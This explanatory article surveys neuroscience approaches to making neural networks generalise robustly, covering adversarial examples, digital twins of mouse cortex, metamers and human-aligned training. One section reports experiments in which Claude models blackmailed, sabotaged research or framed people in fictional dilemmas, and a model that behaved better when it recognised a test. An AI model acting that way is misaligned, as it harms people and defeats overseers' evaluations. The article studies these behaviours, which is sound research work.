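# Neuroscience methods for finding what makes neural networks generalise robustly

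## Robust generalisation, and why researchers look to the brain for it

Robust generalisation means behaving correctly on inputs that differ from the training data, whether by chance, by a change of setting or by an adversary's design. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of examples, but it often gives wrong answers on other inputs. Brains also learn from limited experience, yet people and animals cope fairly well with conditions they have never met. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers therefore hope to find out what brains do differently and build it into artificial networks. They record neurons, model them, compare their activity with that of artificial units and trace the circuits.

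### Two ways to fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong, though a human sees little or no difference. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault gives one in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, using a photograph of his dog. A network correctly labels the dog a chihuahua. Mineault then adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the network confidently labels the picture a microwave.

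The noise is chosen to raise the score for "microwave". An attacker who knows the weights can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker raises that score, and then move every pixel a tiny step in the helpful direction. Suppose for simplicity that the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker can raise the score by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so steps too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Over such short distances, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for this method to work.

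Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent these attacks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who only query a model, watch its answers and adjust the input step by step until they find the boundary between two labels. Researchers have found similar weaknesses outside image recognition, in large language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

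The other kind of failure happens without an attacker, when a network is used on a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical imaging classifier that gets worse when a second hospital adopts it, because the scanners, patients and imaging protocols are different there. One possible cause is a shortcut. Imagine that the first hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, which leaves a faint texture in its images. A network that has learned to detect the texture will do well on both the training scans and the scans set aside for testing, since they come from the same hospital. It will do worse at the second hospital, where the texture is unrelated to illness.

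### Robust and non-robust features

Both failures can be explained by the same thing, the features a network relies on. A feature is any property of the input that the network can compute and use. When the correct label y is either +1 or −1, a feature can be written as a number f(x) that depends on the input x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the training distribution. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every input, that is, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. The outline of a dog's head is probably robust, while a barely visible regularity in the texture of its fur probably isn't.

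Training on ordinary data does not favour robust features over non-robust ones. Mineault and colleagues add that there are many more potential non-robust features than robust ones, so a network that maximises its score on the training distribution is likely to rely on them. On this account, the network that classifies the image as a microwave is working as trained. It uses a cue that did predict the label, and the attacker has reversed that cue.

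The UK AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, that infinitely many functions fit the training examples but disagree elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture, its training procedure and the order of its data. Mineault and colleagues hold that evolution searched for a very long time and selected brains with inductive biases that generalise in real environments. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it doesn't identify those biases.

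People are robust to adversarial examples partly because researchers define these as inputs that humans get right. This definition can also be an argument for studying brains, because if "correct" means what a human would perceive, then the human visual system determines the correct answer.

Recognising unfamiliar combinations of familiar features is a slightly different problem. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant recognises one at once, and one common explanation is that people represent colour, texture and shape separately and can recombine them. A network could instead learn from examples of every combination, and very large training sets go some way towards this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and real scenes can involve further factors, as when a child runs into a snowy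 street where the traffic light has failed.

### How far current models fall short

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network and add the successful attacks to its training data. This helps, but it takes a lot of computing power. In late 2024, Mineault and colleagues reported that the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, had taken about as much computing power to train as the language model GPT-3.5 and still lagged behind humans. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they cited a prediction that human-level robustness would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. UK AISI notes that adversarial training can also generalise poorly and make a model worse at ordinary inputs.

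By 2026, neural networks were much more robust in some domains than in others. Zador and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, call frontier language models "impressively robust" within language. These models handle paraphrases, ambiguous requests and odd formatting that would have caused errors in earlier models, and image and audio generation are improving in the same way. The same paper describes self-driving systems that still fail on rare cases, sometimes fatally, robots that fumble when objects differ modestly from the training examples, and industrial monitors that become less reliable as factory conditions change. These judgements are qualitative and come from people who propose neuroscience as the remedy, but their acknowledgement of the progress in language makes their account of the failures more believable.

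Language models also have unexplained failures. UK AISI lists many-shot jailbreaking, where a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour leads a model to copy it, and the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" cannot supply "B is A". According to the institute, most explanations of such failures are after-the-fact stories, and no existing theory could have predicted them. The practical case for borrowing from brains therefore looks strongest in perception and physical action, while in language it rests more on being unable to predict the next failure.

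### Robustness, specification and assurance

In 2018 the AI company DeepMind divided technical AI safety into robustness, specification and assurance, and Mineault and colleagues use the same division. Robustness means that a system responds safely to unexpected inputs, which includes detecting its own uncertainty. Specification means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend rather than a flawed statement of it or a proxy for it. Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended, for instance by examining its internals.

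Most of the work on neuroscience and generalisation is about robustness. A smaller and more speculative part, on the brain's reward and social circuits, is about specification. A system that generalises perfectly may still pursue the wrong objective in every setting, so robustness does not guarantee correct specification. The work is also relevant to assurance, because methods for working out what a circuit of neurons does can help people inspect an artificial network.

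### What neuroscientists record, and what counts as an explanation

Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces across many neurons or artificial units. The most important brain areas for object recognition form the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular place and angle. Many neurons in IT respond to whole objects or faces and keep responding when their position or size changes, which is roughly the property engineers want in artificial networks.

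Electrodes record spikes directly, with millisecond timing. The current standard is the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon shank with many recording sites. Zador and colleagues describe simultaneous recordings from tens of thousands of neurons across several brain areas, though *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024) estimates that most labs can record hundreds to thousands with such probes or with microscopes. A single Neuropixels session lasts three to four hours at most.

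Calcium imaging detects neural firing indirectly. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, an indicator molecule glows in response, and a microscope films the glow. Researchers lose precise timing but can record the same cells over several days. Andreas Tolias's lab used this method to record tens of thousands of neurons for MICrONS, a project that mapped the activity and wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex, according to the Allen Institute. The largest recordings reach about a million neurons, but only at about three frames per second, according to *Adaptive Intelligence*, and a mouse brain has an estimated 70 million neurons.

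Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, so it can be used in healthy people. It measures blood oxygenation and flow, which lag neural activity by seconds, and each measured point pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. Most data on single neurons therefore come from mice and monkeys, even though people most want to explain robustness in humans.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for what a brain does. The computational level describes the problem, such as identifying an object whatever the angle and lighting. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that solve it, and the implementation level describes the cells and synapses that carry out those steps. Researchers who want to copy the brain's robustness don't know in advance which level they need to copy. Copying every synapse would take a vast amount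 of unnecessary work if only the algorithm matters, but the algorithm alone may leave out biological details that robustness depends on. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any one level will be enough and recommend working on all of them.

### The 2024 roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* is the fullest statement of the programme. Its fifteen authors come from neuroscience, cognitive science and AI, and their central argument is that humans are a working example. People are the only known agents with general intelligence, they perform robustly in conditions far from their prior experience, and they can cooperate. These properties depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so it should be possible to find out how they arise and to transfer them. The roadmap assesses eight routes:

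- Reverse-engineer sensory systems. Researchers would train digital twins, artificial networks that predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus, then take the twins apart and put what makes them robust into AI systems. Stanford researchers and collaborators have built a twin of mouse visual cortex, as Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, describes.
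- Build embodied digital twins. These would model a whole animal from its brain activity and behaviour, and place it with a simulated body in a virtual environment.
- Build biophysically detailed models, that is, simulate a brain from the bottom up using a map of its wiring and measurements of its activity.
- Develop better cognitive architectures by scaling up Bayesian models of human thought, which treat thinking as inference under uncertainty.
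- Fine-tune AI systems on brain data, so that their representations come closer to human ones.
- Build an evolutionary curriculum. A system would pass through something like the stages of natural evolution and pick up safety guardrails on the way.
- Infer the brain's loss functions, meaning the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. A proposal published by the think tank IFP to map the brain's reward circuits belongs here.
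- Use neuroscience methods for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems.

Many of these existed only as white papers, blog posts and short talks, and the roadmap calls them embryonic. It favours approaches that improve safety without making systems much more capable, which is sensible because most earlier borrowing from neuroscience aimed at capability.

An obvious objection is that humans are not safe, since they wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only perceptual robustness and the capacity for cooperation. But that requires knowing which mechanism produces which property, and Mineault's essay in The Transmitter lists why humans resist adversarial examples among the questions that neuroscience has hardly begun to answer. The human brain therefore proves that robust perception is physically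 possible, but not that studying brains is the quickest way to get it.

One worry is that neuroscience may advance too slowly to keep up with AI. Mineault's group estimated in 2024 that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI was doubling every six to ten months.

### Who pays for the work, and for what

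The roadmap came from the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy for longevity research and neuroscience where Mineault works. The emphasis has since moved towards speed. In *Building AI Neuroscience*, Mineault (2026) urges funders to support AI agents to analyse data and design experiments, along with brain atlases and digital twins they could study cheaply. His stated goals are treatments for brain disease and a science of intelligence.

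The Enigma Project at Stanford is closest to the roadmap's sensory route, and its co-lead, Tolias, also co-wrote the roadmap. The project trains a single large model on neural activity, video and behaviour together. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* puts its models at about one billion parameters (adjustable values), while Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight* reports multi-billion-parameter models, recordings from more than 300 mice and training runs on 128 high-end processors. Tolias's stated aim, in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Andreas Tolias*, is AI that is "smarter, more robust, trustworthy, and efficient", which mixes safety with capability. Some of the project's people have since founded Metamorphic, a company that trains foundation models on neural data.

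The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, ran the grant programme most explicitly about safety, the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. It invited proposals to fine-tune models on brain recordings and to use neuroscience tools for interpretability, but it also carried a notice that the focus was shifting. The institute's next call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026, and its typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. The neuroscience topic it names is whole-brain emulation, which it lists as science that a good AI transition makes possible.

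Larger sums go to brain research with other purposes. In November 2026 Stanford announced a privately funded plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and use it to train a model of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project aims to speed up neuroscience and improve clinical care, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The start-up Flourish has raised $500 million to reverse-engineer neurons so that AI will need less electricity, as Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reported. Its $500 million is about a hundred times what Foresight said it awarded in a year across all its AI safety areas.

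## Copying behaviour versus copying the mechanism behind it

Researchers who want an artificial network to generalise as people do must first decide what it should have in common with the brain. The network could give the same answers as people. It could also have similar representations, so that two inputs that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. Or it could share a circuit with the brain, with corresponding units that connect in the same way and perform the same functions. Behaviour is by far the easiest to copy, because researchers can collect millions of human answers online. Copying representations usually requires recordings of brain activity, and copying a circuit requires a wiring map and experiments on what each part does.

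Most AI training copies human behaviour, such as the labels people give to photographs and the text they write. Mineault and colleagues compare the options for copying a system to those of aliens who want to reproduce a car. The aliens might copy only the car's function and build a train or a sled, which also carries people but has little else in common with a car. Or they might copy the parts without understanding them, reproducing every groove on a tyre but making it out of steel.

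### Two rules that agree on every training picture

Suppose two networks are trained to tell circles from squares, using pictures in which every circle is red and every square is blue. One learns to go by shape and the other by colour.

| Picture | Where it appears | Shape rule | Colour rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | Training | Circle | Circle |
| Blue square | Training | Square | Square |
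| Blue circle | Test | Circle | Square |
| Red square | Test | Square | Circle |

Both networks score 100% in training, but the colour network gets every test picture wrong. A network can also mix the two rules. Let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let a network answer "circle" whenever w₁s + w₂c is positive. In training c always equals s, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)s, and the network is right whenever w₁ + w₂ is greater than zero. In the test pictures c equals −s, so the score is (w₁ − w₂)s, and the network is right only if w₁ is larger than w₂. The training pictures contain no information about which weight is larger, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't change that.

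Real photographs have the same problem in a milder form. Mineault and colleagues mention an image classifier that misclassified a cow on sand as a camel, because backgrounds are a fairly reliable cue to the objects in front of them.

Copying a network's representations does not guarantee copying the mechanism behind them. Suppose a teacher network has an internal unit that detects shape, and every training picture shows either a red circle or a blue square. The unit is active for the circles and inactive for the squares, but a colour detector could respond the same way. A student network that learns to reproduce the unit's activity on those pictures could therefore learn to detect colour instead of shape.

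The teacher's activity becomes informative when the pictures vary in ways that the labels don't record. Suppose some of the circles are slightly flattened and the reds range from crimson to orange. All of them are labelled "circle", but the teacher's shape unit responds less to the flattened ones and equally to every shade of red. To match those responses, a student must measure shape. A complete circuit diagram would show more directly whether any path leads from the colour detectors to the output.

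### A robust teacher and its students

Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test the value of copying representations. An artificial network stood in for the brain, so they could generate as much "brain" data as they wanted. The dataset was MNIST-1D, which is artificial and small enough that many networks can be trained on it quickly. They first trained the teacher, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters at every position of the input), on large amounts of this data, using adversarial training to make it robust.

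They then trained some students only to reproduce the teacher's labels, which is called outcome supervision. Other students also had to match the teacher's internal activity at three layers, which adds process supervision, or training on how an answer is produced. The matching used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different. All of these students were trained only on clean examples, meaning inputs not altered by an attack.

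The researchers then attacked the students, changing each input value by up to 0.16. At the smallest dataset size, students that had learned from labels alone gave the right answer 45% of the time, students that had also matched the teacher's representations reached 62%, and students that went through adversarial training reached 68%. Matching representations therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between learning from labels alone and adversarial training, even though these students had never seen an adversarial example. It also improved accuracy on clean inputs.

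Adding RSA matching to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a developer could get the same gain without RSA matching by using about twice the computing power for adversarial training.

The simulation shows that a robust network's responses to ordinary inputs contain information about its strategy that its labels do not, but it can't show that the same is true of a brain. The teacher got its robustness from adversarial training, and its layers corresponded neatly to the students'. The students had access to every unit in those layers without noise, whereas neuroscientists record a noisy sample of neurons. Nobody knows whether the brain's robustness is visible in how those neurons respond to ordinary pictures.

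When Mineault's group repeated the simulation on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, matching the teacher again made students more robust, but the gain shrank as they added noise to the activity and eventually disappeared. They suggest that a digital twin could help by predicting a neuron's response without the noise, but they still describe the direct route from neural data to robustness as "rather narrow". Several groups have tried this route with real recordings from mice and monkeys. They reported gains, but mostly over networks that had no defence.

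### What human judgements can teach a network

Besides labelling pictures, people can say which things look alike, how confident they are and which part of a picture they used. All of these behaviours narrow down what a network might be doing internally.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a set with a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

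Such choices can constrain a representation quite tightly. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the representations of pictures i and j. The method assumes that the probability of judging i and j the most alike of three pictures i, j and k is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

The logarithm of P(i, j)/P(i, k) is Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢₖ, so choice probabilities for enough overlapping triplets determine all the similarities, up to a constant added to every pair. This is nearly the same information that RSA takes from neural recordings. THINGS, the dataset Muttenthaler's group used, contains pictures of 1,854 objects. Labelling the objects gives 1,854 answers, but they can form about a billion triplets.

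The researchers kept a strong pretrained vision model fixed and trained only a small adapter on top of it to imitate the human choices, because fine-tuning a large model directly on so few pictures makes it overfit to them and lose other skills. The adapted model agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, where the ceiling set by human disagreement was 66.7%. This model then served as a teacher, generating millions of human-like judgements about ImageNet pictures that the researchers used to fine-tune other vision models.

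The fine-tuned models became more human-like and also generalised better. On a new test of broad distinctions between categories, their agreement with the majority of people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Fine-tuning helped in 32 of 40 comparisons in which a model had to learn each category from a single example. It also improved accuracy on all four benchmarks where the training and test pictures come from different subpopulations. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

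One change inside the models closely resembles the circle and square problem. Before fine-tuning, one model represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits with the same texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it grouped lizards with other animals.

This is good evidence that copying behaviour can improve generalisation, though some of the gain may come from the teacher, which was already a strong vision model before it was trained on the human judgements. The photographs in ImageNet-A are also unaltered, so that result doesn't measure resistance to adversarial attacks. Other behavioural data may help with attacks. Mineault and colleagues describe work in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Networks that learned to attend to those parts relied less on fine, brittle detail and resisted some adversarial attacks better. Their units also corresponded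 more closely to neurons in IT, although the training used no neural data.

If clicks can do this, brain recordings need some advantage to justify their cost. Mineault's group suggests that recordings might contain information people can't express in behaviour, or might provide more information for the same money. The second advantage looks difficult to achieve at present. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10, by one estimate. The best speech decoder in the group's survey, which used electrodes inside the brain, extracted about 13 bits per second, and the best fMRI result was about 7.

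### Metamers: what a network ignores

A network can do well on ordinary photographs and still differ greatly from people in the image changes it is sensitive to. An adversarial example contains a change that people ignore but that alters the network's response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for changes that people notice but that do not affect the network's response.

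The researchers recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted a picture of random noise step by step until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The adjusted picture is called a model metamer. Because each stage of these networks receives its input only from earlier stages, every later stage also responds to the two pictures in nearly the same way, and the network gives both the same label. If people ignore the same differences between images as the network does, they should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

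Participants chose among 16 categories and did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of standard networks. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without labels produced similar results, as did networks trained to recognise spoken words. Four of the first five vision networks tested were among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting neural responses in the ventral visual stream, so a good score on that benchmark doesn't mean that a network is insensitive to the same changes as the brain.

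Feather's group tested networks trained on artificially stylised pictures, which make a network depend more on shape and less on texture. Reducing the reliance on texture, a known bad cue, did not make the networks' metamers any easier for people to recognise.

Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people, but random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural images, and the more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though with so few networks a moderate relationship remains possible. Two modified versions of the same network were also about equally robust. One began with a block modelled on the brain area V1, and the other had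 filters that prevent distortion when the network shrinks an image. The version with the filters had much more recognisable metamers.

A network's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, was also unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were to people. This suggests that a network can get better at handling distribution shift without learning to ignore the same things people ignore.

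When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually failed too. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network and unnecessary for the task. People might have peculiarities too, but nobody can check, because making a metamer for a person would require full access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network greatly reduce its peculiarities, so they aren't inevitable in a recognition system. They also acknowledge that passing the test proves little, because a network that passed the picture through unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers without recognising anything.

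### Robust networks with different category boundaries

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared where people and robust networks draw the lines between categories. For every pair among four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different categories, such as lion and container ship. They made 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two classifiers' labels.

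People largely agreed with each other. The majority vote of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The classifiers did no better even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

The near-chance figure is slightly less striking than it sounds, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree. Each choice a person makes therefore matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers has to be 50%. None of the four stood out, which is the informative result. According to the researchers' simulations, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86% to 88%, and the others would have fallen below 50%.

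A second comparison avoids this complication. Reznik's group showed the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that resisted attacks best did not agree with participants noticeably more often than the others did.

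The definition of adversarial robustness explains how this can happen. These classifiers had learned to keep their answers stable when each pixel value of a training photograph changes by at most 4/255 of its range. For images that differ more from the photographs, that training does not determine where one category ends and another begins. The test pictures were strange and came from a search for disagreement, so the gap on everyday photographs is probably much smaller. Disagreeing with people about odd pictures may not matter for a medical classifier whose answers doctors can check against a biopsy, but it matters more when the correct answer depends on what a person would perceive.

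### Does training on behaviour change a model's drives?

The same argument applies to specification. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that RLHF and other ways of training outward behaviour seem to leave a model's "internal drives and hidden goals untouched". They compare such a model to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative without caring about anyone. This concern is part of their case for mapping the brain's reward circuits.

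If raters can always check an answer, a model that is honest will get the same ratings as one that is honest only when someone can check, just as the shape and colour networks get the same training score. Training could still affect the model's drives, because it might favour one of the two models even when their ratings are equal. Finding out which one it favours requires experiments.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models from the AI company Anthropic in fictional dilemmas where the models could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, although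 the assistant resisted the temptation in both sets.

A very different dataset worked even better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which faces no dilemma of its own, gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like examples had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

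Kutasov's group also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

All of this is training on outward behaviour. The data are text, even the "reasoning" is an explanation addressed to the user, and nobody matched the model's internal activity to anything. As with the odd-one-out judgements, a fuller record of behaviour seems to rule out more wrong solutions than a record of correct choices alone. That counts against the strong version of Marblestone and Payne's claim, in which behavioural training only ever makes a model better at imitating behaviour without copying the mechanism behind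 it.

Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports experiments in which a model read documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of conversation and autonomous work, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that the benefit Anthropic found is not guaranteed.

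Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a good score can mislead. Its training included examples similar to the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model also often recognised when it was being tested and behaved much better when it did. Kutasov's newer methods, too, have so far been tested only on behaviour. Such tests can show that good conduct carries over to new situations, but not whether the model's drives have changed.

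## Building a model of recorded neurons and taking it apart

Behavioural tests don't show which mechanism produced the behaviour, so neuroscientists also look inside the brain. Recordings alone are limited, because an animal will watch only so many images and nobody can remove filters from its visual cortex one by one to see what changes. Researchers can do both with a digital twin, a model that predicts how the recorded neurons respond to images. Once its predictions are good, they can run a million images through it and remove any part. If an animal's vision is robust because of how those neurons process images, a good enough twin should contain the same processing in a form that people can inspect.

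### Making a twin and scoring it

A recording session yields pairs of an image (or a video clip) and the response of each neuron to it. Most twins learn from these pairs with two parts. The core is a shared network, usually a convolutional one, that turns the image x into a list of features φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x). The readout is a separate set of weights for each neuron, which combines the features into a predicted response:

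r̂(x) = g(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)),

where g keeps the prediction from going negative. Training adjusts the core and the readouts together. Since every neuron depends on the same core, every neuron's data help to improve it. The core is also what robustness researchers want most, because it has to reproduce the processing within a brain area, while a readout only fits one neuron to it.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions r̂ are from the recorded responses r. The simplest choice is the squared error, (r − r̂)². An alternative is the Poisson loss, r̂ − r log r̂, which treats a spike count as a random number whose variance equals its mean. Its slope with respect to the prediction is (r̂ − r)/r̂, so for an error of two spikes, the slope is ten times as steep when the prediction is 1 as when it is 10. This weighting suits neurons because their responses vary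 more from one showing of an image to the next when they fire more. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), the Poisson loss gave predictions 9.6% more accurate than squared error did.

The same variability complicates scoring. No model can predict from the image alone why a neuron fires six times on one showing and nine on the next, so researchers show the test images repeatedly and estimate how much of the variance is noise. The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) then leaves the noise out:

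FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance).

Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, and the model's mean squared error is 7. The model accounts for only 30% of the total variance, but its FEVE is 1 − (7 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75.

The average FEVE also depends on which neurons the researchers keep. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings of 29,608 neurons in mouse V1, with 500 test images shown ten times each. Only 14,504 responded reliably enough to enter the analysis. Excluding unreliable neurons is normal practice, but it means that a high average FEVE describes about half of the recorded cells.

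### How much recording a twin needs

Neuroscientists have studied V1 for more than seventy years, yet Bruno Olshausen and David Field famously estimated that nobody knows what 85% of it is doing. Mineault and colleagues asked how much recording it would take to close that gap with digital twins. They combined ten studies of visual cortex and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time t:

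FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

They extrapolated that reaching a FEVE of 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. The macaque V1 recording would just about fit into one Neuropixels session, while V4 would need recordings over several days. These are best-case estimates, because the studies used different stimuli and processing, and mostly tested their twins on the same kind of natural images they had trained them on.

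They are also estimates for fitting a single neuron, and the core is another matter. Imagine a V1 neuron that responds to an edge anywhere within a small region. If the core supplies only raw pixel values, no weighted sum of them will reproduce this neuron, however long the recording. In simulations, Mineault's group found that a wrong core lowers the whole curve and also slows learning:

FEVE = R²core · σ(a log t + b log R²core + c).

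R²core is the share of a neuron's response that the core could explain with unlimited data. A learned core also improves with data, and the group assumed that it follows a curve of the same shape, R²core = σ(a_core log(t × neurons) + c_core). When they fitted these curves to a published set of mouse V1 results, the slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

Those slopes imply very different data requirements. Since σ(z) equals 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.8 at z = ln 4, or about 1.39, going from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the data needed by e^(1.39/slope) if the logarithms are natural. That factor is about 3.4 for the readout and about 10,000 for the core. (With base-10 logarithms, the factors are about 17 and 1.7 billion.) The factor of 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because it extrapolates a five-parameter curve, fitted to one study, far beyond its data. A lab also wouldn't have to record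 one animal for 10,000 times as long, because the core's data are measured in recording time multiplied by neurons and can be pooled across sessions and animals.

### Sharing one core between animals

Wang's group used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice watched natural videos with their heads fixed but were free to run on a treadmill. The group trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of data from around 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. Two extra modules handled differences that have little to do with visual processing. One used eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position, and the other used running speed and pupil size, which reflect how attentive the animal is. Removing either module made predictions 2% to 3% less accurate.

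The researchers then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to four new mice. To reach a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 on natural videos, twins trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes of recording, and twins with the shared core needed less than 30. The saving was larger for drifting Gabor patches, which are small moving patches of stripes. There the shared core reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, and the individual twins took over an hour. (Mineault and colleagues give this saving as 16 minutes against 76, the longest recording in the experiment.)

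Every part of the twin had been trained only on natural video, not on Gabor patches. It also predicted responses to still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of drifting dots better than the individual twins did. In a further test on three mice, Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's preferred edge angle in both the animal and the twin. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preferences, the two angles typically differed by 4°.

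Another result is harder to explain by the statistics of video. Each neuron's readout has 512 feature weights, and a simple classifier using only these weights identified the neuron's anatomical type, out of 11, 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The twin had received no anatomical information. Cell types sit at different depths and imaging quality varies with depth, so the classifier could have been detecting noise levels, but the weights still improved on a classifier that already had the depth. The twin seems to have captured real properties of the neurons. It also generalises under distribution shift, although all the new stimuli were fairly simple and none was adversarial.

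The Enigma Project at Stanford tried the same thing at a much larger scale in *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), training models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. The models can predict neural activity from video, the neurons' own recent activity, the activity of other neurons, or a mixture of these. They can also infer running speed and pupil position from neural activity.

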